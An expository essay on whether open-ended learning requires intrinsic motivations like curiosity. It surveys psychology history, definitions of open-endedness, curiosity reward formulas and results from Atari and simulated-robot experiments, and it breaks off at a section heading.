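# Does Open-Ended Learning Require Intrinsic Motivations Such as Curiosity?

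## What open-ended learning and intrinsic motivation mean

Open-ended learning is learning that keeps producing new skills or knowledge, as judged by an observer, with no fixed end point. Children are the usual model. A child who can stack blocks goes on to build bridges out of them without following a set curriculum. In most machine learning, by contrast, an engineer picks a task and the system trains until its score stops rising. Researchers in developmental robotics, a field that tries to build robots that learn somewhat as infants do, want to know what would keep a machine learning past that point. Many of them answer that it needs motives of its own, especially curiosity. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "motives of its own" and "curiosity" mean.

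Much of the work on the question uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The learner, or agent, repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. Its policy maps H(t), the history of observations and actions up to time t, to a probability for each available action. A reward function maps H(t) to a real number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In the goal-conditioned version, both functions also take a goal as input, so a single agent can learn to fetch a cup when given one goal and open a door when given another.

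This mathematics does not specify where the reward comes from. An extrinsic reward is a score for success at a task set from outside the agent, such as one point for getting out of a maze. An intrinsic reward is a score computed from the agent's own learning, knowledge or abilities, whatever the task. In the same maze, it might be how much the agent has improved at predicting what is around the next corner. An intrinsic motivation, or drive, is a lasting tendency to seek intrinsic reward, and curiosity is the intrinsic motivation to learn how the world works.

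### Where the idea comes from

The distinction began in psychology as an objection to Clark Hull's theory of learning. In the 1940s Hull held that animals learn whatever reduces a bodily drive, and he traced the drives to four needs (food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain), which left out curiosity. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) collects cases of laboratory animals behaving in ways the theory did not predict. In 1930 Nissen reported that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze. Butler's rhesus monkeys learned to solve discrimination problems when the only reward was a chance to look around. Montgomery gave rats with no unmet bodily needs a choice between exploring a maze and returning to the nest, and they preferred the maze. Harry Harlow's monkeys kept working at mechanical puzzles without any reward, and in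 a 1950 report he became the first scientist to use the term "intrinsic motivation".

Hull's defenders tried several ways to fit exploration into his theory. One proposal was that novelty makes animals anxious and exploring relieves the anxiety, but frightened animals explored less. Another was that exploring had led to food often enough to become attractive by association. But animals explore soon after birth, before any such association could form, and their exploring was slow to fade when it went unrewarded. Other psychologists named new drives, for exploration, for manipulation, or for avoiding boredom. None of these rested on a bodily deficit, so they were not drives in Hull's sense. The argument about food returns in the literature on machines, where an agent may explore for the sake of exploring or only because exploring tends to lead to other rewards.

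Robert White argued in 1959 that theorists should stop patching their existing theories of motivation. He proposed that animals and people have an innate tendency to take satisfaction in producing effects and developing their capacities, which he called effectance motivation. Daniel Berlyne had been studying the features of a stimulus that draw an animal's attention, and he singled out complexity, novelty and surprise, as Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014) recount in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*. Both emphases survive in computing. Some intrinsic rewards track knowledge, beginning with Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward an agent for improving its predictions, and others track competence at skills.

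Most later writers borrow their definition from Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), which defines people as intrinsically motivated when they do something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". Researchers usually measure this in the laboratory by leaving people alone with a task and some distractions, giving them no reason to continue, and timing how long they keep at it. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes in detail a 1971 experiment in which Deci used this measure. Twenty-four participants worked on spatial puzzles over three sessions, and in the second session one group earned a dollar for each puzzle solved. After the payments stopped, this group spent much less of their free time on the puzzles than they had at the start, while the unpaid group declined less. With so few participants the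 effect was only marginally significant, but Ryan and Deci cite a later meta-analysis, which they co-wrote, that found the same pattern for nearly every kind of expected, tangible reward tied to performance. The two kinds of motive can therefore interfere with each other in people, whereas in a reinforcement learning program they are two numbers that the designer can add.

Psychology experiments provide strong evidence that many animals explore without being rewarded for it. None of these experiments removed this tendency to see whether learning would stop, so they are evidence that curiosity exists but only weak evidence about whether anything else could drive learning in its place. Some evidence from the same period even suggests that learning doesn't require curiosity. Edward Tolman's rats learned the layout of their surroundings without reinforcement, but showed this learning only later,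 when a reward gave them a reason to use it. Tolman concluded that learning goes on all the time and that only action needs a motive.

### Two definitions of open-endedness

The meaning of open-ended learning has had less attention than that of intrinsic motivation. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, note that hundreds of papers use the phrase "open-ended learning" and very few define it. Their own definition is deliberately minimal. It describes a process that produces tokens over time, where a token can be anything, such as a goal, a behaviour or a new kind of organism. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process produces a token that is new to that observer. The number of distinct tokens therefore has no upper bound.

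Minimal definitions of open-ended learning include some odd cases. Sigaud and colleagues give the examples of an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and a vehicle that aims at ever higher speeds, each closer to its maximum. One remedy is to assume a more demanding observer, who would not consider the next integer new. Another is to require the process to generate new spaces of goals as well as new goals within one space, although a process could generate trivial spaces too.

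A group at Google DeepMind, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put the extra demand into the definition itself. Their observer watches a sequence of artifacts and keeps a statistical model that predicts the ones to come. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

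- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is some T′ later than T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: for every T, and any two times t < t′ before it, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random noise illustrates why both novelty and learnability are required. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and from then on every future frame is equally unpredictable, so novelty fails. If someone keeps switching the television to channels with arbitrary, unrelated statistics, each switch is surprising, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. The counting agent isn't open-ended either, at least for an observer who has worked out the rule "add one" and so finds no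 later number harder to predict than the last.

The definitions also differ on how long learning must continue. Sigaud and colleagues require an infinite horizon. Since no experiment can run forever, they suggest plotting how many new goals an agent discovers or masters and extrapolating. If the curve levels off at a constant, the agent is not open-ended, but even slow logarithmic growth would count. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended for a finite period. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Novelty in its abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended over that period. The finite definition seems more useful in practice because every system built so far falls under it.

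Both definitions describe what a process produces, and neither guarantees that the learner improves. Sigaud and colleagues concede this about their own definition, and in Hughes and colleagues' formulas the observer is the one who learns. Neither definition includes a drive. Sigaud and colleagues left it out deliberately, objecting that earlier attempts combined autonomy, intrinsic motivation and abstraction into one concept and so obscured what was specific to open-ended learning. They define both an autotelic agent, which generates and pursues its own goals, and an open-ended agent whose goals all come from outside. Hughes and colleagues' first example is AlphaGo, a Go program from a family of systems that improve by playing against themselves.

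The meaning of "open-ended" therefore does not imply that a drive is needed, and anyone who believes one is needed has to argue for it. Some definitions obscure this because they already include an answer. In *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, Baldassarre (2019) uses the term for agents that acquire knowledge and skills *autonomously* over long periods, for later use on tasks that a user sets. The REAL competition, a robotics contest built on that idea, has two phases. In the first, a simulated arm can play with objects but receives no goal or reward. In the second, it must recreate particular arrangements of those objects. A drive may well help in the first phase, but the rules exclude a teacher or task generator from that phase, so a good result cannot show that either would have done worse.

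### The claim that only intrinsic motivation will do

The strong form of the claim traces back to Baldassarre's *What are intrinsic motivations?* (2011). According to Sigaud and colleagues (2023), that paper holds that *only* intrinsic motivations, suitably translated into algorithms, have the potential to produce open-ended learning machines and robots. Its abstract uses the same phrase about potential, but without "only", to explain why the cognitive sciences were taking an interest in the concept. In 2014, Baldassarre and colleagues made the milder claim that intrinsic motivations "facilitate" a virtually open-ended acquisition of skills. Still, Baldassarre is also an author of the 2023 report, and the strong version is the one worth testing.

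Baldassarre's reason is biological. Extrinsic motivations such as hunger help an animal acquire material resources, and they work by monitoring the body. When blood sugar falls, the animal looks for food and eats, and the meal strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Intrinsic motivations help the animal acquire knowledge and skills, and they work by monitoring changes inside the brain. He adds that food is useful more or less when the animal gets it, while a skill such as prising things open may be useless at first and may help the animal get food a year later.

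The argument is that open-ended learning consists largely of learning things that will be useful later. Learning them changes nothing in the body at the time, so a signal that monitors the body cannot reinforce it, but a signal that monitors learning itself can. To keep acquiring skills before it needs them, a learner must therefore have this second kind of signal, which is an intrinsic motivation.

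This argument is fairly persuasive for an animal with no teacher, but it is weaker for machines. Baldassarre says that extrinsic motivation in a robot measures progress on the user's goals. Those goals need not be limited to four needs or subside as hunger does after a meal. A user, or a program standing in for one, can set a new task every time the learner masters the last. The argument also assumes that a later reward cannot shape what an agent does now, but reinforcement learning is largely designed to credit early actions for later results. How well it does this over very long delays is an empirical question, and a real difficulty for anyone who wants to do without intrinsic rewards.

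Hunger returns, but according to Baldassarre, the motivation to acquire a particular piece of knowledge tends to disappear for good once the agent has it, unless the agent forgets. A curious agent in a small room will therefore run out of things to be curious about, so open-ended learning also depends on the environment. Generating its own goals doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep learning either, because, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, it may keep drawing them from the same limited set.

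### Four things "requires" can mean

People who say that open-ended learning requires curiosity may have any of four claims in mind.

- The learner must have curiosity as a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake.
- The reward used in training must contain a curiosity term, meaning an intrinsic reward for learning about the world.
- The learner must behave exploratively: it must try things whose results it does not yet know.
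- Something in the whole system, inside the learner or outside it, must select what is worth learning next.

An agent can explore, keep learning, or be trained with a curiosity reward without being curious in the fuller sense. An oil company drills test wells in places it knows little about because it wants to find oil. This is instrumental exploration, undertaken because the information should help with another goal. A pupil who works only for marks can go on learning for years if a good teacher keeps choosing the next problem. A designer may add a curiosity term to the training reward and still not get a curious agent. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned that reward, so the trained agent might only have habits that look inquisitive in familiar surroundings, and might seek nothing in particular elsewhere.

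Different evidence would count against each claim. A single system that kept acquiring skills on task reward alone would refute the claim about the training reward, but not the claim about selection. A system that learned indefinitely from recorded data, without taking any actions, would refute the claim about exploratory behaviour, unless one counts the exploring done by the people who produced the data. The claim about selection is the hardest to refute and is nearly trivial, since any learner with finite time learns some things before others. It is substantive only if learners eventually stop learning from undirected experience, as happens with the noisy television, so that some process must keep finding material that is both new and learnable.

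Baldassarre's reason bears most directly on selection. It supports the view that some signal has to track learning, because bodily needs will not. Concluding that the learner's own reward must include a curiosity term requires the further premise that nothing outside the learner tracks learning. Concluding that curiosity must be a final goal also requires a premise about how training on such a reward affects the agent's aims.

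## Curiosity as a reward for learning about the world

To build a curious agent, a designer has to express curiosity as a number that reinforcement learning can increase. The usual approach is to score either the mistakes or the improvement of the agent's world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after an action. The choice matters because some scores that sound like curiosity produce an agent that watches random noise.

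### How the loop works

A curious agent, according to Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, has four parts: a world model, a learning algorithm that keeps improving it, an intrinsic reward that measures the improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner that looks for actions which earn that reward. One step of the loop goes like this:

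1. The policy picks an action, and the world model predicts the next observation.
2. The agent acts and receives the actual observation.
3. The program measures how far the prediction was off.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the world model so that it would do better in a similar situation.
5. The program computes an intrinsic reward, either from the error or from the change in the model, and the reinforcement learner adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

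Training the world model reduces its errors, but training the policy alongside it may send the agent to places where those errors are large.

If the agent also has a task, the designer typically adds the task reward and the curiosity reward, r = r_ext + η · r_int, where η is the weight on curiosity. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) warn that this changes the problem the agent is solving. An intrinsic reward that never fades can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task.

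### Three formulas

Let h be everything the agent has observed and done up to and including its latest action, and let o be the observation that follows. The world model gives o a probability p_old(o | h) before it learns from o, and p_new(o | h) after. For information gain the agent also needs a set of hypotheses θ about how its environment works, with probabilities b_old(θ) before the observation and b_new(θ) after it. With logarithms to base 2, all three rewards come out in bits:

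- Surprise: r = −log₂ p_old(o | h). The less probable the observation was, the higher the reward.
- Learning progress: r = log₂ p_new(o | h) − log₂ p_old(o | h). The reward is the improvement in the model's prediction of o once it has learned from o.
- Information gain: r = Σ b_new(θ) · log₂ [b_new(θ) / b_old(θ)], summed over all hypotheses θ. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old, and it is zero if the observation leaves the beliefs unchanged.

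Information gain is the theoretical ideal of the three. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, cite a 2011 result by Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber that the optimal way to explore is to maximise information gain. But it is also the hardest to compute, because the agent has to represent its hypotheses explicitly and update the probability of each one, which is rarely feasible in a rich environment. Surprise is easier to compute because it needs only the prediction the model has already made.

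### A coin and a box

Suppose an agent can watch either flips of a coin it knows to be fair or a box with a light. The light shows red or green at each look, and the colours repeat every three looks. The agent initially considers the eight possible patterns equally likely.

Every toss of the coin has probability ½ and so gives −log₂ ½ = 1 bit of surprise. The agent already knows everything about the coin, so its predictions and beliefs don't change, and learning progress and information gain are both zero.

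At the first look into the box, red fits four patterns and green fits the other four, so the colour also gives 1 bit of surprise. But the observation rules out half the patterns. The probability of each remaining pattern rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the information gain is 4 × ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ⅛) = 1 bit. The updated model would give the observed colour a probability of 1 instead of ½, so learning progress is 1 bit as well. The second look leaves two patterns and the third leaves one, after which the agent predicts every colour with certainty.

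| Reward in bits | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, every toss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box, each of the first three looks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box, every later look | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise has no reason to open the box, because the coin gives it just as much reward from the start. If it does open the box, it will leave after the third look and watch the coin forever. An agent that seeks learning progress or information gain looks into the box three times, after which it has no preference between the box and the coin. Researchers call the first agent's problem the noisy TV problem, after a television showing random noise, and Burda and colleagues later observed it in experiments with trained agents.

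Schmidhuber argues that a policy can learn from a reward even if the reward disappears as soon as the agent earns it. He imagines a world full of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. An agent that seeks learning progress can learn a simple rule, "open the next unopened red box". It can then use past rewards to predict where it will learn something in places it has never visited.

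The coin in the example is a special case because the agent knows its odds. If the coin may instead be biased, and the agent considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, the first toss still gives 1 bit of surprise, but it also gives about 0.28 bits of information gain because it is evidence about the bias. Learning progress is about 0.42 bits, since the model's probability for the side that came up rises from ½ to ⅔. After a hundred tosses, the expected information gain is about 0.007 bits per toss, and it keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tosses. So a curious agent will reasonably watch an unfamiliar source of noise for a while, and then get more reward elsewhere.

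This limits how long curiosity can last. On average, an agent cannot gain more information about its environment than it lacked to begin with, which for the box is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The information gained from the coin with unknown odds has no such limit, but it grows only logarithmically and is still under ten bits after a million tosses. Caron and colleagues prove that rewards of this type converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works. They consider this an advantage, because the agent can then get on with its task. For open-ended learning it is a drawback, as with the curious agent in a small room, because the same decline in reward that frees the agent from the noisy television also ends its curiosity about any fixed world it can learn.

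The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues requires both novelty and learnability. Elmoznino and colleagues suspect that the novelty condition is redundant, since a model can only keep making progress if it keeps encountering information it doesn't yet have. The biased coin is a difficult case for this suggestion, because progress on it never quite stops, yet later tosses are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Elmoznino and colleagues do add that progress must not stagnate, and one could count progress at a rate of 1/n as stagnation, but then the definition has to include the rate of progress.

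### From prediction error to compression progress

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) describes Schmidhuber's first curious agent, which dates from 1990. The agent's reward was proportional to its world model's prediction error. Schmidhuber expected the model to learn from its mistakes in the parts of the world where its error was high. The error there would then fall, and the controller would get "bored" and go somewhere else. He later acknowledged that this assumed the model would improve wherever its error was high.

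Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identified two situations where that assumption fails. In one, the environment is random, so the error stays high whatever the model does. In the other, the environment follows rules that are hard for this particular model to learn, and the agent would do better to start with something easier. To handle either situation, the agent must estimate how much more learning would improve the model. Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment reacts.

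His solution was to add a "confidence module", a second network that learns how large the world model's error tends to be in each situation. The intrinsic reward is the change in this estimate when the network learns from a new observation. Random noise makes individual errors vary but barely changes the long-run estimate, so it produces little reward. He tested this in a simulated world of 100 states that reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster with the curiosity reward than with random exploration, because the agent soon found the states where its predictions could still improve and concentrated on them.

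Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) next replaced squared error, which is a crude measure when the world is probabilistic and the best possible prediction is a set of probabilities. The agent in their paper, *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, counted what followed each action in each state, estimated probabilities from the counts, and received a reward for how much each new observation changed the estimates. They tried several measures of that change, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found that all of them shrink roughly as 1 over the number of visits.

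The smaller test world had ten states. In nine of them, each action always had the same result, and in the tenth, every action sent the agent to a state chosen at random. The agent learned to head for the tenth state as quickly as possible. This was the right thing to do, despite the resemblance to the noisy television, because the agent didn't know the odds there and needed many samples to estimate them, whereas a single trial settled each action in the other states. After about a thousand steps, the curious agent's model was far worse than the one from random exploration, with a total divergence from the true probabilities of 68 against 3, but after 262,144 steps it was about three times better. In a larger world with 100 states, random exploration took 1.6 billion steps to come close to the true probabilities, and the curious agent took 26 million.

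These speed-ups are large, but they come from tiny worlds and a comparison with the weakest available competitor. Storck and colleagues more or less concede this when they call for comparisons with better exploration methods. They also mention that curiosity helped the agent collect external reward in one environment but slowed it down in another.

Statistics of this kind cannot capture every regularity. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the digits of π as an example. A learner that estimates the odds of the next digit from the last few will never do better than chance, so it would treat π as noise and lose interest. Yet a very short program generates all the digits, while storing a million of them as if they were random takes about 3.3 million bits, far more than the program. Schmidhuber concluded that the reward should track compression in general, of which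 statistical prediction is only one kind.

Let C(p, H) be the number of bits needed to write down a predictor p together with corrections for everything it gets wrong about the agent's history H. The reward for compression progress is then

r = C(p_old, H) − C(p_new, H),

the number of bits that the latest improvement saves. The length of the predictor is part of the cost, because otherwise a "predictor" that simply stored the whole history would get a perfect score. Both predictors have to face the same history, including the newest observation. If the program tested the old one on yesterday's data and the new one on today's, an easy day would pass for learning.

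Under this reward, a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring, because the room is already as compressible as it will ever be and the noise never becomes compressible. Schmidhuber points out that an agent can also earn this reward without new data, by finding a better explanation of what it has already seen, which was not possible with the earlier rewards. A theorist who spends a year working only with old measurements could be curious in this sense.

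No program can compute the shortest description of arbitrary data, and even an approximation requires storing the agent's entire history and reprocessing it every time the predictor changes. Schmidhuber suggested doing some of this in occasional "sleep" phases, but noted in 2010 that practical implementations had looked only at parts of the history. The most general version of the theory therefore has the least experimental support. He extends it to music, jokes and scientific discovery, and broadens curiosity to include the desire to create regular data as well as find it. His evidence for these extensions is mostly anecdotal, such as his own grin while learning to juggle, though he proposes controlled experiments to test whether people enjoy a pattern most while their predictions are improving fastest.

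Schmidhuber argues for a built-in curiosity reward on grounds of efficiency, without claiming that it is necessary in principle. In the 2008 paper he says that an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power would discover curiosity by itself wherever it helped to earn external reward. But he argues that real agents have limited computing power and may rarely see an external reward, so learning to be curious from scratch could take far too long. This argument depends on how rare external rewards are.

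### Measuring curiosity with a sequence model

Measuring learning progress in a modern neural network takes a lot of computation, because the program has to retrain the world model after each observation to see whether it has improved. Large sequence models, which include the models behind chatbots, seem to offer a shortcut. They predict the next item in a sequence, and their predictions improve as they process more of it even though their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. If the sequence consists of observations, perhaps this improvement can serve as a curiosity reward for a separate policy.

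Elmoznino and colleagues examined how far this can work. They assume that the sequence model is as good as it could be, so that its predictions are exactly those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who starts with the right prior over environments. Their result about surprise is a precise statement of the noisy TV problem:

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise.

The noise term is the uncertainty about the next observation that would remain for someone who knew exactly how the environment works. The sum is 1 = 0 + 1 for the fair coin, 1 = 1 + 0 for the first look into the box, and 1 = 0.28 + 0.72 for the first toss of the coin with unknown bias. In a deterministic environment the noise term is zero, so surprise is a good reward there, and the designer of an agent may need nothing more elaborate.

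Where there is noise, the designer would like to subtract the noise term. The main theorem of Elmoznino and colleagues states that any reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions has an average that differs from the information gain in at least one environment. The predictions must be about the actual sequence of events, but they can be made with parts of the context hidden. Finitely many predictions give only a finite amount of information about the prior over environments. Elmoznino and colleagues can therefore construct two priors that agree on everything those predictions depend on, so that the reward has the same average under both, even though the information gain differs.

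Their best attempt rewards the agent for each observation according to how much worse the model would have predicted the rest of the sequence without it. Noise earns no reward, since a coin toss doesn't help predict later tosses of a coin with known odds. But knowing where a moving ball is now helps predict where it will be next, even for an agent that has nothing left to learn about how balls move. The reward wrongly counts this help as learning, however long the sequence gets. It can also undercount learning, because later observations might have taught the agent the same thing, but this error disappears in long sequences.

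Ordinary learning progress has a different problem. To compute it, the model must learn from a transition and then predict the same transition again from the same starting point, but in general a sequence model can only predict what comes next.

Both problems go away if the result of an action depends on the action and on the hidden facts, but not on the current state of the world. Many experiments meet this condition. When a chemist tests a series of compounds, for example, each result depends on the compound and not on the one tested before it. This setting has no moving ball to distort the first reward. Learning progress also becomes computable, because the program can use the model to predict what would happen if the agent repeated its last action. On average, the first reward is never more than the information gain, and learning progress is never less. For the coin with unknown bias,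 learning progress was 0.42 bits and information gain was 0.28 bits. In long sequences both rewards converge on the information gain, but learning progress does so only as the information gain itself approaches zero.

Elmoznino and colleagues ran all their experiments in this favourable setting. In one, the policy chose points on a plane and received readings of a hidden function, with heavy noise on alternate squares of a checkerboard. A policy trained on surprise did worse than choosing points at random, and the quality of the data it collected declined during training even as its reward went up. Policies trained on the other two rewards did as well as one trained directly on the final test score. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, surprise worked about as well as any other reward until the experimenters added a colour that scrambled the feedback. It then did worse than random play.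 Results were similar in a game where the player discovers how potions transform stones.

For large sequence models, this means that surprise, the easiest reward to extract, is safe only where there is little noise. A language-model agent that browses the web with such a reward could earn a high reward by reading lists of random serial numbers. An agent that selects independent experiments can have a much better reward, at least if its model is well calibrated. For an agent in a persistent world, where each action changes the situation for the next, no reward of this type is right in every environment. The theorem does not show how large the error is in typical environments of this kind, and Elmoznino and colleagues did not test any. A small error might do little harm in practice. The theorem also covers only rewards based on a finite number of predictions, so a designer could still try to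 read the model's beliefs from its internal activity, or update its weights and measure the improvement directly.

Assuming an ideal predictor leaves out further difficulties, several of which Elmoznino and colleagues discuss. Large models trained on broad data are often poorly calibrated. A model that has learned from random behaviour may also predict badly in the unusual situations that a curious policy seeks out. For open-ended learning, the most serious limit is probably memory. The context window has a fixed size, and in-context learning improves more slowly as the window fills, so a long-lived agent would probably need to update its weights from time to time to retain what it has learned. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, make this retention part of the definition of curiosity. However well an agent chose its experiments, they would call it curious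 only if what it learned from its environment outlasted the context window.

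## What curiosity rewards achieved in games and simulations

Researchers have tested curiosity rewards mainly in video games and simulated robotics, and mainly on tasks whose own reward is rare. Suppose an agent walks down a passage with 20 forks, where it must turn left or right. A wrong turn ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that turns at random will reach the reward about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. All the other attempts score zero, so they give a reinforcement learning algorithm no reward to learn from.

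A bonus for reaching parts of the passage that the agent has never seen rewards each correct turn, so the agent can learn the route one fork at a time. If it never repeats a mistake, it fails at most 20 times and reaches the end by attempt 21. The bonus works this well only because wrong turns are dead ends. If they led to further forks, the passage would be a tree with over a million ends, all equally new, and the bonus would at best keep the agent from visiting the same end twice.

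The designer could instead give a point for each correct turn, or save the agent's position after each one and restart it from there. Random choice can also work when there are few forks, since a fast simulator can run a million attempts. But with 60 forks, it would take about 36,500 years at a million attempts per second. When rewards are rare enough, an agent may learn nothing at all without a method that speeds up learning.

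### Counting visits to a screen

The best-known test of this kind is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a maze of rooms full of traps. To earn the first reward, a golden key, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, scored zero after 200 million frames. It used ε-greedy exploration, usually taking the action it rated best and occasionally a random one.

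Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, gave a similar agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. In small worlds the usual bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a state. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so N would nearly always be zero. They replaced it with a pseudo-count N̂, which they calculated from a model that estimates how probable each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ, and would give it probability ρ′ after seeing it once more, then

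N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For a model that only counts, a screen that has appeared once in 100 frames has ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, and the formula gives 1, the correct count. A model that detects similarities between screens can give a high pseudo-count to a screen whose exact pixels are new but which resembles many earlier ones.

With this bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, and one run scored 6,600 points. Bellemare and colleagues also trained a different learner, A3C, on 60 Atari games. A3C failed to do clearly better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

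A count bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which is not quite the same as rewarding it for learning how the world works. Bellemare and colleagues connect the two by proving that, for a suitable class of models, the information gain from a screen is never more than 1/N̂. But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a small alarm environment in which the policies that earn the most from a count bonus skip an informative inspection. A surprise reward runs into the noisy TV problem in the same environment.

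### Curiosity without a task

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents without any task reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The only reward was the world model's prediction error. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can get a high score just by trying to stay alive. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Predicting a compressed description of the next screen worked better, even when the description came from a neural network with random weights.

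The best version of the curious agent scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and another curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has already learned to predict. A curious agent is therefore rewarded for hitting bricks and staying alive, even though it never sees the score. However, beating random play is a weak test, and curious agents did not beat it in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

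Burda and colleagues also tested adding curiosity to a task reward, in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms where the agent earned that reward only by reaching the goal. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, never found the goal on the task reward alone. With curiosity added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. To test the noisy TV problem, the experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

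*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, a method meant to avoid the problem by not predicting what happens next. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent visits. The second network's error is the bonus, which is low for familiar screens and high for unfamiliar ones. The first network always gives the same output for the same screen, so chance events in the game do not keep the error high.

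PPO with this bonus averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 without it and 4,753 for an average human player. A version with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen averaged only 400, because the agent kept going back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway. It therefore kept earning the bonus there, as it would from a noisy television, although nobody had designed the doorway to have this effect.

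The RND agents got high scores but did not plan far ahead. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors and leave two easier doors shut. The agents rarely did this, and Burda and colleagues say that their method cannot handle exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

### The same bonuses on 60 games

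These successes came from different learners with different amounts of training, and the most impressive came from one game. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested four bonuses separately on 60 Atari games, using the same learner, Rainbow, a strong successor of DQN. Two of the bonuses were pseudo-counts, one was RND, and one rewarded prediction errors.

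On Montezuma's Revenge, Rainbow did poorly with ε-greedy exploration but averaged close to 5,000 points with either a pseudo-count or an RND bonus. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy did significantly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. This did not change when the bonuses were tuned on different games, or when training on the hard games was extended from 200 million frames to a billion. The losses fit Caron and colleagues' warning about bonuses that never fade. A designer can reduce the bonus's weight during training, but then has to decide when the agent has explored enough.

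Those six games had counted as hard because DQN could not learn them with ε-greedy exploration. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) suggested that newer learners do better because they can more accurately identify which earlier actions led to a reward. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018) similarly reports that a count bonus was essential on Montezuma's Revenge, while changes to the network and its training produced large gains on Gravitar and Venture.

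The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RND, since it left out other techniques that contributed to the original score. It also does not show that the bonuses are useless. Whether a game requires a curiosity reward depends partly on the learning algorithm. PPO scored zero on Venture without RND and 1,859 with it, whereas Rainbow did as well with ε-greedy exploration as with any bonus.

Curiosity can also save time on later tasks, though not on all of them. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which *URLB* (2021) describes, lets an agent explore with a simulated body before it has a task, then measures how well it learns one. In about 8,000 experiments with eight algorithms and 12 tasks, the best methods that reward prediction error did about as well as the best that reward varied data. Methods that reward distinct skills did much worse, perhaps because they could represent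 only a small number of skills. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) repeats the test with agents that learn a world model while exploring. Rewards for prediction error or varied data worked better for simulated walking bodies, but with a robot arm, random actions were among the more effective methods.

### Going back to saved positions

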